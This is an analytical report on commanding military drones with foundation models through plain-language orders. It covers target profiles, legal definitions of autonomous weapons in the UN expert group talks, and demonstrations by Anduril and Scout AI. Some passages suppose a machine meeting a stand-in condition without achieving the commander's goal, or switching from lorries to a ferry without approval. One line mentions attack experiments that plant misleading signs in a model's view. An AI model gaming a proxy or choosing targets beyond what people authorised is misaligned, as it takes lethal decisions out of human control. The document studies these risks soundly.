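# Foundation models and natural-language tasking of military autonomous systems

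## How a weapon is told what to attack

Natural-language tasking means giving a machine its mission in ordinary speech or writing instead of menus, coordinates or code. Since 2024, armed forces and companies have tried it on drones and ground vehicles. The words go to a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can do many tasks without retraining for each. An operator can specify a movement, such as "move forward 10 meters", or specify a result and leave the movements to the software. "Find the red vehicle", an example from the New Atlas article *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, specifies a result.

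The United States wants commanders to be able to task whole fleets in natural language. In *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million for a working orchestrator, software that turns a commander's order into tasks for several uncrewed vehicles and follows their progress. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), wanted commanders to use plain language "that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The Pentagon plans to publish results once the competition ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

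A commander who has stated an effect, a limit, a time and a priority hasn't yet named a target, and a person or a program has to supply one before a weapon can fire. Much of the debate on autonomous weapon systems (roughly, weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them) starts from a different assumption, that designers decide in advance what the weapon will strike and the weapon then searches for a match. Examining that assumption first helps show whether an order in plain words fits it.

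### A place and time, or a profile

A gunner who fires a shell at a map reference chooses where and when to strike. The gunner may be wrong that the target is there, but the shell needs no description of it, so anything with a location can be a target. Article 36, a British non-profit (not the treaty article of the same number, which obliges states to review new weapons), calls this applying force to a "where and when", a phrase from a 2019 discussion paper on target profiles by its director, Richard Moyes. He contrasts it with applying force to a "what", in which a person activates the weapon over an area for a period, and sensors and software determine exactly where and when it strikes. Landmines, naval mines, missile defences and some guided missiles have long worked this way.

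Any weapon of this sort needs a target profile, which is the set of conditions, detected at least partly by sensors, under which it applies force. Many landmines respond to weight, certain anti-armour munitions to heat and shape, some torpedoes to sound, and some missile defences to a radar signature.

The pressure mine is the plainest example of a weapon whose target profile also fits things it was not meant to attack. It is designed for enemy soldiers, but it explodes when more than about 10 kg presses on its spring-loaded plate. Because weight is the whole profile, a farmer, a child or a cow fits it as well as an infantryman does. Anti-vehicle mines have a stricter profile, commonly around 150 kg, which should spare people on foot but doesn't always. Researchers at Loughborough University, whose work Article 36 cites, found that a skipping child can exert a downward force above that threshold.

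The objects that match a weapon's target profile differ from those its user wants to hit, and the overlap varies from weapon to weapon. A profile made up of the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships may match little else. A profile based on the heat of vehicle engines will match a bus, and a commander who uses such a weapon against armoured vehicles in an area with civilian traffic has to know that. Article 36 adds that the mismatch matters more the longer the weapon operates and the more objects it encounters.

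*Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), a podcast from the same organisation, describes two translations between the intention and the strike. First, during development, engineers turn a human concept, such as "tank", into a pattern of sensor data, and they have time to test what else matches the pattern. Then, in use, the weapon compares incoming data with that pattern.

Natural-language tasking moves that first translation to the moment of the order. The 2019 paper nearly anticipated this when it proposed a ban on profiles that change or develop inside a weapon during use, because a commander can't make a legal judgement about a profile that doesn't exist yet. It allowed profiles to be swapped between uses, provided that the new profile was approved for that system and the commander understood it. If the commander describes the target in words and the machine only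 matches that description, the order looks like a swap between uses, though nobody has tested that particular description. If the machine derives the description after activation, this looks like the change during use that Article 36 wants to prohibit.

### Three sample orders

How much the commander has supplied depends on the order. Three examples cover most of the range:

1. "Destroy the blue lorry parked beside the north hangar."
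2. "Attack any armoured vehicle inside this area before noon."
3. "Stop the enemy resupplying across the bridge tonight."

Order 1 refers to a single object but doesn't settle which one. There may be two blue lorries, or one that looks grey at dawn. The lorry the commander saw an hour ago may have driven off and been replaced by another. Roboticists use the term "grounding" for linking words to particular objects, places and times. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, notes that grounding requires a robot to recognise categories and also to pick out the right object among similar ones.

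An endnote in the 2019 paper puts weapons in a separate category if a person has already chosen the specific object, or at least a specific sensor reading of it, such as one radar return that a missile then follows. In Order 1, the commander has chosen a lorry in words but has not chosen a sensor reading, so the order fits this category only if the machine sends back a picture and the commander confirms it. Without that step, "blue lorry beside the north hangar" is a profile that the commander hopes only one thing will match.

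Order 2 is the closest to a traditional profile. It specifies a class of target, an area and a deadline, and Article 36 wants a person to control the last two. But it doesn't specify whether "armoured vehicle" includes an armoured ambulance, a police carrier, a bank's cash van or a burnt-out hull. An engineer building a heat profile would have had to decide these cases and could have tested the answers, whereas a commander giving the order over the radio probably hasn't thought about cash vans. Because it says "any", the order also lacks a limit on the number of strikes, which the 2019 paper would have a commander set.

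The commander in order 3 names an effect but does not say what, if anything, must be attacked to achieve it. The candidates include supply lorries, the bridge itself, a fuel depot on the far bank, and the ferry that the enemy will use once the bridge is down. An attack may be unnecessary if a drone hovering in plain sight keeps the convoy from setting out. Article 36 objects to treating several distinct military objectives as a single one, which an order like this encourages.

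It is also hard to tell when order 3 is complete. Gao and colleagues use the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it somewhere. The robot may carry out every motion correctly and still leave the cup dirty, so checking cleanliness requires a separate sensor test. No sensor can directly detect whether resupply has stopped, so somebody has to choose a stand-in, such as an hour without traffic on the bridge. The machine can then meet that condition without achieving the effect the commander wanted.

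"Loosely specified" therefore means different things for the three orders. In the first two, the goal is fairly clear but the description of the target is loose. In the third, the commander has set the goal but hasn't described any targets. The same drone with the same software could receive all three, so any judgment has to consider the order as well as the system.

### The models that read the order

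A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, takes text and produces text. It can turn order 2 into a tidy list of steps, but it has no images of the area. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together. *VISOR* (2026), a paper on testing robots, explains that developers typically train a VLM on enormous collections of captioned images, which ties words to visual content. This makes open-vocabulary detection possible, which means finding objects in images from any text description, without a fixed list of trained classes. A VLM can therefore look for a "blue lorry" without an engineer preparing it for that phrase, but no engineer has checked what else the phrase matches. Article 36 had already warned that, with machine learning, the objects that trigger a false match may not resemble the target in any way a person could see.

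A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs movements. At each control step, according to *MANGO* (2026), the model receives camera images, the instruction in words and the robot's physical state, and returns a short sequence of actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name for models that generate control commands directly and excludes those that only pick from a set of ready-made skills.

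That exclusion matters for weapons because a program that picks from a menu leaves a readable line, such as "track vehicle 3", which a supervisor or another program can stop. A stream of control commands contains no such line. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines the internals of two models that produce such commands and notes that, despite their success on tasks, the strength of their language grounding (how far the words determine the movements) remains unclear. In a room with one cup, for example, a robot can obey "pick up the cup" even if the word "cup" has no effect on what it does. Much of the detailed evidence on these models comes from robot arms handling objects, so applying it to a drone looking for a lorry relies partly on analogy.

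An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes agents as systems that can plan, reason and use tools to complete real-world tasks, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It also found that models are less reliable over many steps and limited in tasks that involve the physical world.

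*AerialClaw* (2026), an open-source framework for drones, uses a language model to choose actions one at a time, without a full plan written in advance. At each step, the model receives the mission, the available skills, a summary of the sensor data, the state of the world, the history so far and any relevant past experience. It outputs a structured decision that names the next skill and its settings. A separate program validates the decision, the drone carries it out, and the resulting observation goes back to the model. *Chat with UAV* (2025) splits the work between a planning agent, which classifies the user's request and drafts a plan, and an execution agent, which maps the plan onto a predefined library of commands.

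*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), a study of language models managing groups of drones, concluded that the model needs a dedicated execution layer, with tools that accept only certain kinds of input and guardrails that operate during flight. Such checks can reject a malformed command or a waypoint outside the permitted area. They don't confirm that the lorry in the picture is the one the commander meant, so a well-formed command can still target the wrong vehicle.

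### From speech to engagement

The table follows order 2, the armoured vehicles, through the whole chain. Real systems may merge or skip steps.

| Step | What it produces for order 2 | What can do the work | What a person can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | A written sentence | Speech-recognition model | The transcript |
| Text to plan | Boundaries, a deadline, a description to search for | Language model or agent | The plan, including the wording of the description |
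| Plan to vehicle tasks | A strip of ground for each drone | Agent, or ordinary scheduling software | Which vehicles go, and which carry weapons |
| Search | Flight paths and video | VLA, or a conventional autopilot | Little, apart from a recall |
| Recognition | A box around an object, with a label | VLM, or a conventional detector | The object in the picture |
| Engagement | A strike | VLA, or conventional guidance | The strike, or an abort while there is time |

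A foundation model can handle one of these steps or nearly all of them, so saying that a weapon "uses a language model" explains very little. *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) proposes using separate models for separate steps, with human oversight throughout, and gives a search-and-rescue example. An "intent translator" interprets the operator's words using the map and the selected drones, then outputs a validated sequence of commands. A "perception grounder" takes a phrase such as "follow the red sedan" and one drone's video, then outputs a box that stays on that car. A "coordination planner" spreads several drones around a single waypoint. In this design, the software resolves ambiguity against both a map and an image, and an error in either step is enough to send a drone after the wrong thing.

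Target recognition can use radar instead of an ordinary camera. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), a feasibility study, adapts a language-vision model to classify targets in radar images, caption the images and answer questions about them.

The narrowest reported role is at the start of the chain. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) cites two people familiar with the American orchestrator competition, who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting authority. However, a graphic in one of the bids placed the company's software in a box marked "Orchestrator", between the operator and the machines. The two accounts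 may be compatible, but how much "translation" involves depends on the order. For the blue lorry, it is close to clerical work. Translating "stop the enemy resupplying" into instructions that a drone can carry out requires choosing what the drone goes after, and the software makes that choice if no person has.

The person's place in the chain also changes what they approve. A commander who approves the plan for order 2 approves the phrase "armoured vehicle" before anyone has seen a vehicle. Approval at the recognition step covers a specific vehicle in a specific picture, and because a human has then assessed the sensor data, the weapon no longer falls within Article 36's category of force applied to a "what". Late approval is therefore probably safer for the first two orders, if the picture is good and there is time to look at it. Gao and colleagues point out that the world keeps moving while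 a robot senses and computes, so a suitable target position can be out of date before the action starts.

For order 3, late approval isn't enough. An operator who sees a ferry on the screen and a button marked "confirm" can judge whether it is a ferry, but can't see why the machine chose it over the lorries, because that choice was made several steps earlier, in the plan. Donovan also asked that the human always have a clear understanding of what the system is doing "and why", and the "why" is harder to convey with a picture and a button.

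### Kinds of evidence

The chain from spoken order to strike has already run in a public demonstration: New Atlas reported that the start-up Scout AI showed a team of drones destroying a target on simple verbal orders from a human. One demonstration can't settle how such a system would read each of the three sample orders. The evidence on that comes in nine kinds, each of which bears on part of the chain:

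- Legal texts set out what states and international bodies take an autonomous weapon to be. Does an order in plain words count as a target profile under their wording?
- Field demonstrations and military trials show machines acting on spoken or written orders. What exactly did the operators say, and who chose the target?
- Benchmark tests measure open-vocabulary detection. How often does the software find the right object from a description, and what does it find when the object isn't there?
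- Controlled experiments give models ambiguous orders. Do the models ask, or do they pick a reading and carry on?
- Other experiments translate orders into formal specifications, statements in a language with exact rules, so that software can check a plan against them. How much of the commander's meaning survives?
- Attack experiments place misleading text or images in a model's view. Can a painted sign change what the machine goes after?
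- Studies of operators look at people who command machines by conversation. Do they notice when the machine has taken an order differently from the way they meant it?
- Legal analysis deals with the weapons review, the check that a state makes before it fields a new weapon. What is there to review if the tasks arrive only at the moment of use?
- Policy documents record what governments, armed forces and companies allow. Do their rules distinguish between an order that names a lorry and one that names an effect?

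## Legal texts: does an order in plain words count as a target profile?

The main definitions of autonomous weapons don't mention orders in plain language, so readers have to infer from more general wording how the definitions treat them. The answer determines whether a drone that takes such orders falls under rules on autonomous weapons. It also determines whether the commander or the machine counts as having written the target profile, which matters because some proposed rules are much stricter about profiles that a machine produces for itself.

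### What the weapon does after activation

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, first published its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* in October 2025. The paper defines autonomous weapons as those that select one or more targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Under this definition, once a person has activated the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the strike on the basis of a "generalized" target profile, such as the shape, the infrared or radar signature, or the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore can't determine in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

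Order 2, the armoured vehicles, easily fits this definition. Whether Order 1 fits depends on the word "generalized", because the commander has one lorry in mind but the drone has only a description that another lorry might fit. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes "locking on" to a pre-defined target, so it does not cover a drone that follows a lorry someone has marked on a screen, but it probably does cover a drone that searches for the lorry.

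With order 3, the resupply across the bridge, the weapon has no target profile when the commander finishes speaking. It will still strike something in response to what its sensors detect, and some set of conditions must be met when it does. Article 36 argued in August 2019 that a weapon can't get from sensing to force without a structure that links the two, whether that structure is pre-defined or developed inside the system. Order 3 therefore still requires a target profile, but leaves the machine to produce it.

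The ICRC also distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, from objects that become military objectives through their purpose or use. Recognising the second kind depends on context, which generalized profiles capture poorly. A blue lorry, a ferry or a bridge is ordinarily civilian until someone uses it for the enemy. Of the three sample orders, only order 2 names something that is usually military by nature, so a sensor profile is poorly suited to the most precise order.

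Campaigners use a shorter test. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, describes autonomous weapons as selecting and engaging targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". Anyone who favours such a functional definition can reply that natural-language tasking changes nothing. The weapon picks the object from sensor data in all three orders, so the definition already covers them.

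That reply is largely right about coverage. The words only start the search, and sensor data determine which lorry the drone hits, although a lawyer for a drone maker would point out that a spoken order is also human input, and that order 1 is quite detailed. But the reply settles little. It puts a landmine in the same category as a drone with order 3, even though the person who lays the mine at least knows what will set it off.

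### What a person chose beforehand

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and prioritise those targets and even choose when to fire, as long as the operator decides which targets or groups to engage. Homing missiles that lock on after launch can also qualify as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes it likely that only the selected targets come into the seeker's view.

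On this wording, a drone with order 1 looks semi-autonomous, because the commander selected a lorry and the software has to find it. But the rule for homing missiles suggests that this holds only if the crew has good reason to expect that just one lorry will fit the description.

Whether a weapon carrying out order 2 is autonomous depends on whether "any armoured vehicle inside this area" is a specific target group. If it is, the distinction becomes much less useful, since the operator of almost any autonomous weapon picks a class of target in some sense. The better reading is that the weapon is autonomous, but the phrase leaves room for argument, and the label affects which approvals the weapon needs. With order 3, the operator has selected nothing, so a weapon that carries it out alone is autonomous.

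The same question about groups came up at the United Nations, where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The group's Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, repeatedly revised a draft known as the rolling text. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists versions dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, then a draft final report in July, a revision on 3 September and the final report.

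In the December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), such a system is "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". It must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target", with no human operator intervening as it does so. Three qualifications follow:

- Under subparagraph A, a system stays inside the characterization even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".
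- Under B, it stays inside even if someone can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy objects.
- Under C, states may later modify the characterization or exclude certain types of system.

Subparagraph A deals directly with orders in words. A commander who says "armoured vehicle" at least sets a parameter of the target, and doing so doesn't remove the drone from the scope of the December text. Order 1 probably falls within that scope too, because the drone must still find the lorry and nothing in the text exempts a target that a person has already singled out.

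The June version contained such an exemption, under which a system falls outside the characterization if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets" that it will engage. Delegates quoted and debated this exemption in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session that opened on 31 August. (Software produced the transcripts, and the United Nations doesn't treat them as official records, so individual words may be wrong.) In den Bosch proposed adding a second "specific", before "group". He considered the change stylistic, since he had always intended the word to apply to both, and the American delegate had thought the addition redundant.

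The added word "specific" matters for order 2. The armoured vehicles inside an area are a group of targets in any ordinary sense, so under the June wording an armed force could have argued that its commander had determined the group and that the drone was exempt. It is much harder to argue that those vehicles are a specific group. In den Bosch also rejected "group of specific targets", because that would treat each member as an individual target.

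On 4 September, hours before the experts adopted their report, he read his understanding into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. The system is still covered if they name only a category or class and leave it to work out which of those objects to engage, which is almost exactly what order 2 does.

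The exemption does, however, cover an order similar to order 2, such as "Attack the armoured column that crossed the ford at dawn," because a person chose the group. It applies even though the drone still has to work out which vehicles belong to the column, and an ambulance may have joined it since. The drone is exempt only from whatever extra rules states eventually attach to autonomous weapons. As the French delegate noted, international humanitarian law still governs a system in which a human does the targeting.

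Order 1 is hard to classify because whether the exemption applies would depend on how many blue lorries are parked beside the hangar when the drone arrives, which the commander may not know. If there is one, the commander has determined the specific target, but if there are two, the order describes a small class and the machine picks the target from it.

### Capability, components and lethality

In den Bosch also put on record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterization, and that the purpose a system was designed for, or its primary function, makes no difference. This departs from the American directive, which refers to what a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage. It also fits poorly with the exemption, because a drone's capability stays the same from one attack to the next, whereas the exemption depends on what people determined for a particular attack. A drone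 that can carry out order 3 would fall within the characterization because of its capability, but its user might still claim that it fell outside in a particular attack with a marked lorry.

The most workable way to combine the two is to use capability to decide which systems states must test and review before use, and to apply the exemption only to a given attack. The statement by In den Bosch somewhat supports this approach, because he wanted delegates to read the paragraph as a single package that includes any use of a system with the capability. But he didn't address the case of one machine that receives different kinds of order.

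The phrase "functionally integrated" affects which components count as part of the weapon system. In natural-language tasking, the model that interprets the order may run on a laptop or a distant server, while another model on the drone finds the target. France read the characterization as including components in different physical places. On that reading, a language model that turns order 3 into a list of vehicles to hunt is part of the weapon system, even if its supplier considers it a translator. The United States disliked the phrase and offered another, under which the components' "integrated functions" enable the system to identify, select and engage. That wording would also make the whole chain part of the weapon system, since it attributes those tasks to the system and not to any one component.

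Delegates also argued about lethality. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes an earlier draft that defined "lethal" as capable of causing a person's death. The December text dropped that definition and kept only the clarification about non-lethal use. In August the United States still wanted the characterization to require engagement "with lethal force", while France objected that humanitarian law has no definition of lethality. The dispute matters for Order 1 because the lorry may be empty, in which case a drone that destroys it kills nobody. The December wording would still cover the drone, but under the American proposal its owner could argue that it falls outside the characterization.

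### What "identify" adds

The ICRC and the American directive define autonomous weapons by two tasks, selecting and engaging targets. The UN text also requires a third, identifying them, which led to a dispute during 2025 over what "identifying" means. It can mean recognising that an object fits a description someone has already supplied, or working out the description itself, which amounts to forming the target profile.

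If "identify" has the latter meaning, the characterization would cover only weapons that write their own profiles, because a system must perform all three tasks to fall within it. It would exclude a naval mine and a drone with order 2, because a person supplied the description. Of the sample orders, only order 3 would still be covered. The ICRC warned of this narrowing in 2025. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the Chair's team put "identify" back into the text and added subparagraph A in response to the concern.

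Subparagraph A rules out the narrow reading, in which "identify" means setting the parameters of the target, because it covers a system even when a human has set them. The 2026 drafts went further and covered a system even when people determine "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". In August the American delegate asked to delete the last three words as redundant because, in his view, determining a set of potential targets already included setting the criteria for engaging them. The phrase was still in the text on 4 September, when In den Bosch explained it.

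The American delegate said that the people who design a target determine its characteristics, while the people who program the weapon set the criteria that determine whether it engages. Natural-language tasking upsets this distinction. With order 2, a commander sets the criteria in the middle of an operation, without the programmer's tools or time for tests. This doesn't affect whether the drone falls inside the characterization, but it greatly affects how well anyone understands what the drone will strike.

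Some of the August statements could still bring back a narrow scope. Italy supported the exemption because it limits a future instrument to cases in which operators "do not intervene in defining the object". Taken literally, that wording would exclude order 2, since the commander defines the object as an armoured vehicle. But Italy probably didn't mean it literally, because the same statement accepted that a system can remain within scope when it needs initial parameters from an operator.

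South Africa proposed that a system should "positively identify" its target, to add certainty and help with accountability. If this were part of a characterization, the owner of a drone that can't reliably tell a tank from a tractor could claim that the drone falls outside the characterization because it can't positively identify its targets. Reliability is better handled as a requirement for systems that the characterization already covers.

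### The three orders compared

The table applies only if nobody approves a picture of the target before the strike. If someone does, that counts as human intervention, and most of these definitions no longer apply. This is true even for order 3, where the person may be confirming a ferry that the machine chose. The ICRC's paper excludes software that only helps people decide, so the system that chose the ferry can fall outside the definitions.

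| Definition | Order 1: the blue lorry | Order 2: any armoured vehicle | Order 3: stop the resupply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Probably inside, unless the weapon is already locked on to that lorry | Inside | Inside |
| Article 36, 2019 | Inside, unless a person chose the object itself or a sensor reading of it | Inside | Inside, and prohibited under its proposal if the profile forms during use |
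| US Directive 3000.09 | Probably semi-autonomous | Probably autonomous; "specific target groups" is arguable | Autonomous |
| UN text, December 2025 | Probably inside | Inside | Inside |
| UN text, June 2026 | Outside, if the words fit only one lorry | Inside as the Chair intended it; the wording is arguable | Inside |
| UN text, September 2026, on the Chair's reading | Outside, if the words fit only one lorry | Inside | Inside |

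Results under the definitions are most uniform for order 3, the loosest of the three, and vary most for order 1, where the commander has been most precise. The definitions clearly cover a weapon whose user says little about the target, but it is harder to determine how much a user must say before the choice of target counts as the user's own.

### Who writes the profile?

A definition can apply without settling what the order itself is. A commander's lawyer might describe the prompt as an ordinary target profile written late. That description fits order 2 best, and it is consistent with subparagraph A and with Article 36's willingness to let users swap profiles between uses.

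A target profile is a set of conditions on sensor data, but an order gives only a phrase such as "armoured vehicle". The model turns that phrase into conditions that neither the commander nor an engineer can list. In a policy note of November 2019, Article 36 proposed prohibiting weapons whose profiles come from machine learning in such a way that commanders don't know what conditions will actually trigger the use of force. Applied strictly, this would rule out using a vision-language model for any of the three orders, however well the commander phrased them, because the objection is to how the model matches words to images.

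The August paper was more lenient. It accepted that a commander need not know the values of individual sensors, provided that he understands the practical implications and that testers have established what triggers the weapon, including things it was never meant to hit. A developer could try to meet that standard for a fixed menu of, say, forty approved phrases, but would have no test to rely on for whatever a commander happens to say at the time. It is therefore only half right to describe the prompt as a late profile, because the commander writes the phrase but the model turns it into something a sensor can match.

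A different defence is that the prompt is a human choice of target, so the weapon isn't autonomous. The exemption in the 2026 text and the American category of semi-autonomous weapons both support this defence, and Türkiye told the experts that it would accept drafting changes only if they preserved the exemption in full. The defence works for a lorry that someone has marked or a formation that someone has identified, but it weakens if the words of the prompt could also describe something else.

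A test based on wording would give armed forces a reason to phrase their orders carefully. "Attack the armoured vehicles in this area" sounds more like a choice of particular targets than "attack any armoured vehicle in this area", but a drone might do exactly the same thing under either order. The Chair's example of a formation suggests a better test, whether the people responsible knew of particular vehicles and meant those. An investigator could check that against surveillance records, but couldn't establish it from the wording of the order alone.

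Critics can argue instead that the machine writes the profile from the prompt. In August 2019, Article 36 raised a similar possibility, that systems might one day construct profiles internally instead of receiving them ready-made. It connected this idea with a definition Germany had proposed, which covered only futuristic systems that would assess a changing situation "without reference to a set of pre-defined goals" and decide on the most suitable approach. Article 36 took this to mean roughly that Germany wanted to worry only about weapons that define their own target profiles, on the assumption that such a weapon would also set its own goals.

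In Order 3, the commander has fixed the goal, but the machine still has to decide whether lorries, a ferry or a fuel depot should count as targets. Read literally, the German definition would not cover this case because the goal is pre-defined. Article 36's proposal would cover it because it concerned the conditions for applying force, not the goal. Germany has since supported a broader text. In August 2026, Brazil spoke on behalf of 39 states, including Germany, and called the June version a sufficient basis for negotiations.

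Article 36's ban on profiles that change or develop during use comes in two versions. The August paper made no exceptions, while the November note banned only changes that a human commander had not approved. If the software turns order 3 into "cargo lorries on the northern approach road" while the drones are still on the ground, and the commander reads and approves this, the mission resembles order 2 and neither version need apply. If the software settles on lorries in flight and later switches to the ferry, the August version prohibits the switch, but the November version would allow it if the commander approved the ferry first.

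Whether a derived profile complies with the August rule therefore depends largely on when use begins. Activating a mine is a distinct act, but with an orchestrator the commander's last act may be to give the order, after which planning, launch and search follow without a break. If activation means launch, the software can write the profile beforehand and comply with the rule, even if no person has seen the profile. If activation means giving the order, the software derives everything from order 3 during use. The ICRC's phrase "initial activation by a human" fits this second reading somewhat better, since giving the order is the last thing the human does. Requiring a person to approve the derived profile would make the exact moment when use begins matter less.

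### Changing the mission in flight

One measure in the December version of the UN text seems to address this problem directly. Under it, states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". It is one of several measures meant to secure human judgement and control.

Delegates kept revising the measure. On 31 August Türkiye complained that the Chair's latest suggestions had dropped the words "while active in an operational context", which might extend the requirement beyond the operational phase. Türkiye wanted systems to keep enough autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves under jamming, cyber attack or poor communications. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said that the text now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially"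 were unhelpfully vague. The numbering also changed, and the measure appears to be paragraph 36D of the final text.

On 4 September Türkiye stated for the record that it reads paragraph 36D as still letting a system act by itself, for example to navigate or protect itself, within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. Joining the consensus didn't commit other states to this interpretation, but it is a natural one, because a rule against changing the parameters leaves a system free to act within them.

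The measure restrains a drone less when the commander's order is less specific. If a drone with order 2 starts attacking unarmoured lorries, it has changed the class of target, and the measure clearly applies. If a drone with order 3 moves from lorries to a ferry, it may not have changed any of its mission parameters, because the commander never mentioned lorries. Those parameters are the bridge, the night and the end of resupply, and the drone is still within all of them.

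States could deal with this by requiring the parameters to include types of target. Elsewhere, the December text already lists types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements among the things users should limit. Order 3 contains no type of target, so someone would have to add one before launch, and order 2 would need a maximum number of strikes. With those limits written down, a person would have to approve a switch from lorries to a ferry. Türkiye's reading would then do much less harm, because the authorised parameters would be narrow.

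### After the Review Conference

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the following week's preparatory meeting, records In den Bosch setting out the report's two recommendations, that the treaty's Review Conference consider and endorse the elements and that it decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions.

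At the Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November, states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most states favoured a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before.

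For now, the UN characterization doesn't bind anyone. In den Bosch called it a working characterization, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that it was descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. The distinction between a specific group and a class, which decides how the text treats order 2, rests partly on the Chair's explanation of 4 September. States can confirm, rewrite or drop it over the next two years, and they haven't decided whether the result will be law.

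## Field demonstrations and military trials, 2024 to 2026

Whether a person has chosen a specific target depends on the orders commanders give these systems and what the commanders see before a strike. There is little public evidence on either. Companies stage most of the demonstrations, choose which footage to release and seldom publish the full orders, and armed forces may keep their most advanced trials secret. The published cases still show at which steps the software could make choices.

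### Short phrases and a prepared plan

On 10 September 2024, the American defence company Anduril flew four small jets for about a dozen visitors at an airfield in West Texas. One engineer controlled all four by voice and keyboard. The fullest account is *Sneak Peek* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, whose reporter watched the flight on a trip Anduril paid for.

The engineer said "Mustang, fence in", and the formation went into action. When a simulated enemy aircraft approached, a synthetic voice requested authorization to intercept it, and the engineer answered "Authorized, commit all". The voice made a second request after the aircraft entered a no-fly zone. The engineer said "Mustang 11, engage!", and one jet fired a simulated missile.

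The spoken phrases started routines that planners had already prepared. Before a flight, planners use Anduril's Lattice software to draw the patrol boundary, choose ready-made formations and behaviours, and require the jets to request permission before they engage.

This may not have needed a language model. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes software that converts speech to text and back, replies in the standard "brevity codes" of American and NATO pilots, and uses context from the mission plan, but it doesn't mention a language model. A simple lookup table could connect "fence in" to a stored routine. A model would matter more if the pilot didn't keep to the codes, which Anduril seems to want eventually. Its director for air dominance, Kevin Chlan, said pilots don't want to direct each robot separately and would rather "give teams intent".

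The jets' mission resembled order 2, which concerned armoured vehicles, because planners had defined a zone and the software looked for intruders in it. But a person approved the interception of a particular aircraft and then the shot at it. Because of that approval, the attack would not count as the use of an autonomous weapon under most of the legal definitions.

The demonstration didn't test whether the engineer's approval was sound. The jets lacked the sensors that a real combat drone would carry, so Anduril simulated the sensor data too. The engineer had no real aircraft to misjudge, such as an airliner that had strayed into the zone and looked like an attacker.

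### A plan written from the order

The start-up Scout AI gave a foundation model a much larger role. In a press release of 18 February 2026, the company described a demonstration in Central California with one ground vehicle and several drones (Scout AI, 2026). A commander entered "mission intent" through the company's interface, and its software, Fury, drafted a plan and submitted it for approval. Fury then assigned each vehicle tasks and revised them as the situation changed. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and worked out the order of the next steps. The mission ended with a damage assessment.

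The release doesn't quote the commander's order or give the size of the model. It says Fury can run "at the edge", meaning on or near the vehicles, but doesn't say where it ran that day. It also doesn't mention explosives, although New Atlas reported that the drones destroyed their target. NextGen Defense, describing the company's footage, reported that one drone moved in to attack while another kept watch and generated the report.

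NextGen Defense's account differs from the company's in two details. It mentions several ground vehicles where the company mentions one, probably by mistake. It also says that Fury "verifies mission plans" before assigning roles, whereas the company says that Fury submits the plan to the commander. This difference matters more, because only the company's version has a person approving the plan. No independent account settles which version is right, since New Atlas gives Scout AI as its source and Flaherty's trade-press account, in *Swarm control*, closely follows the company's release.

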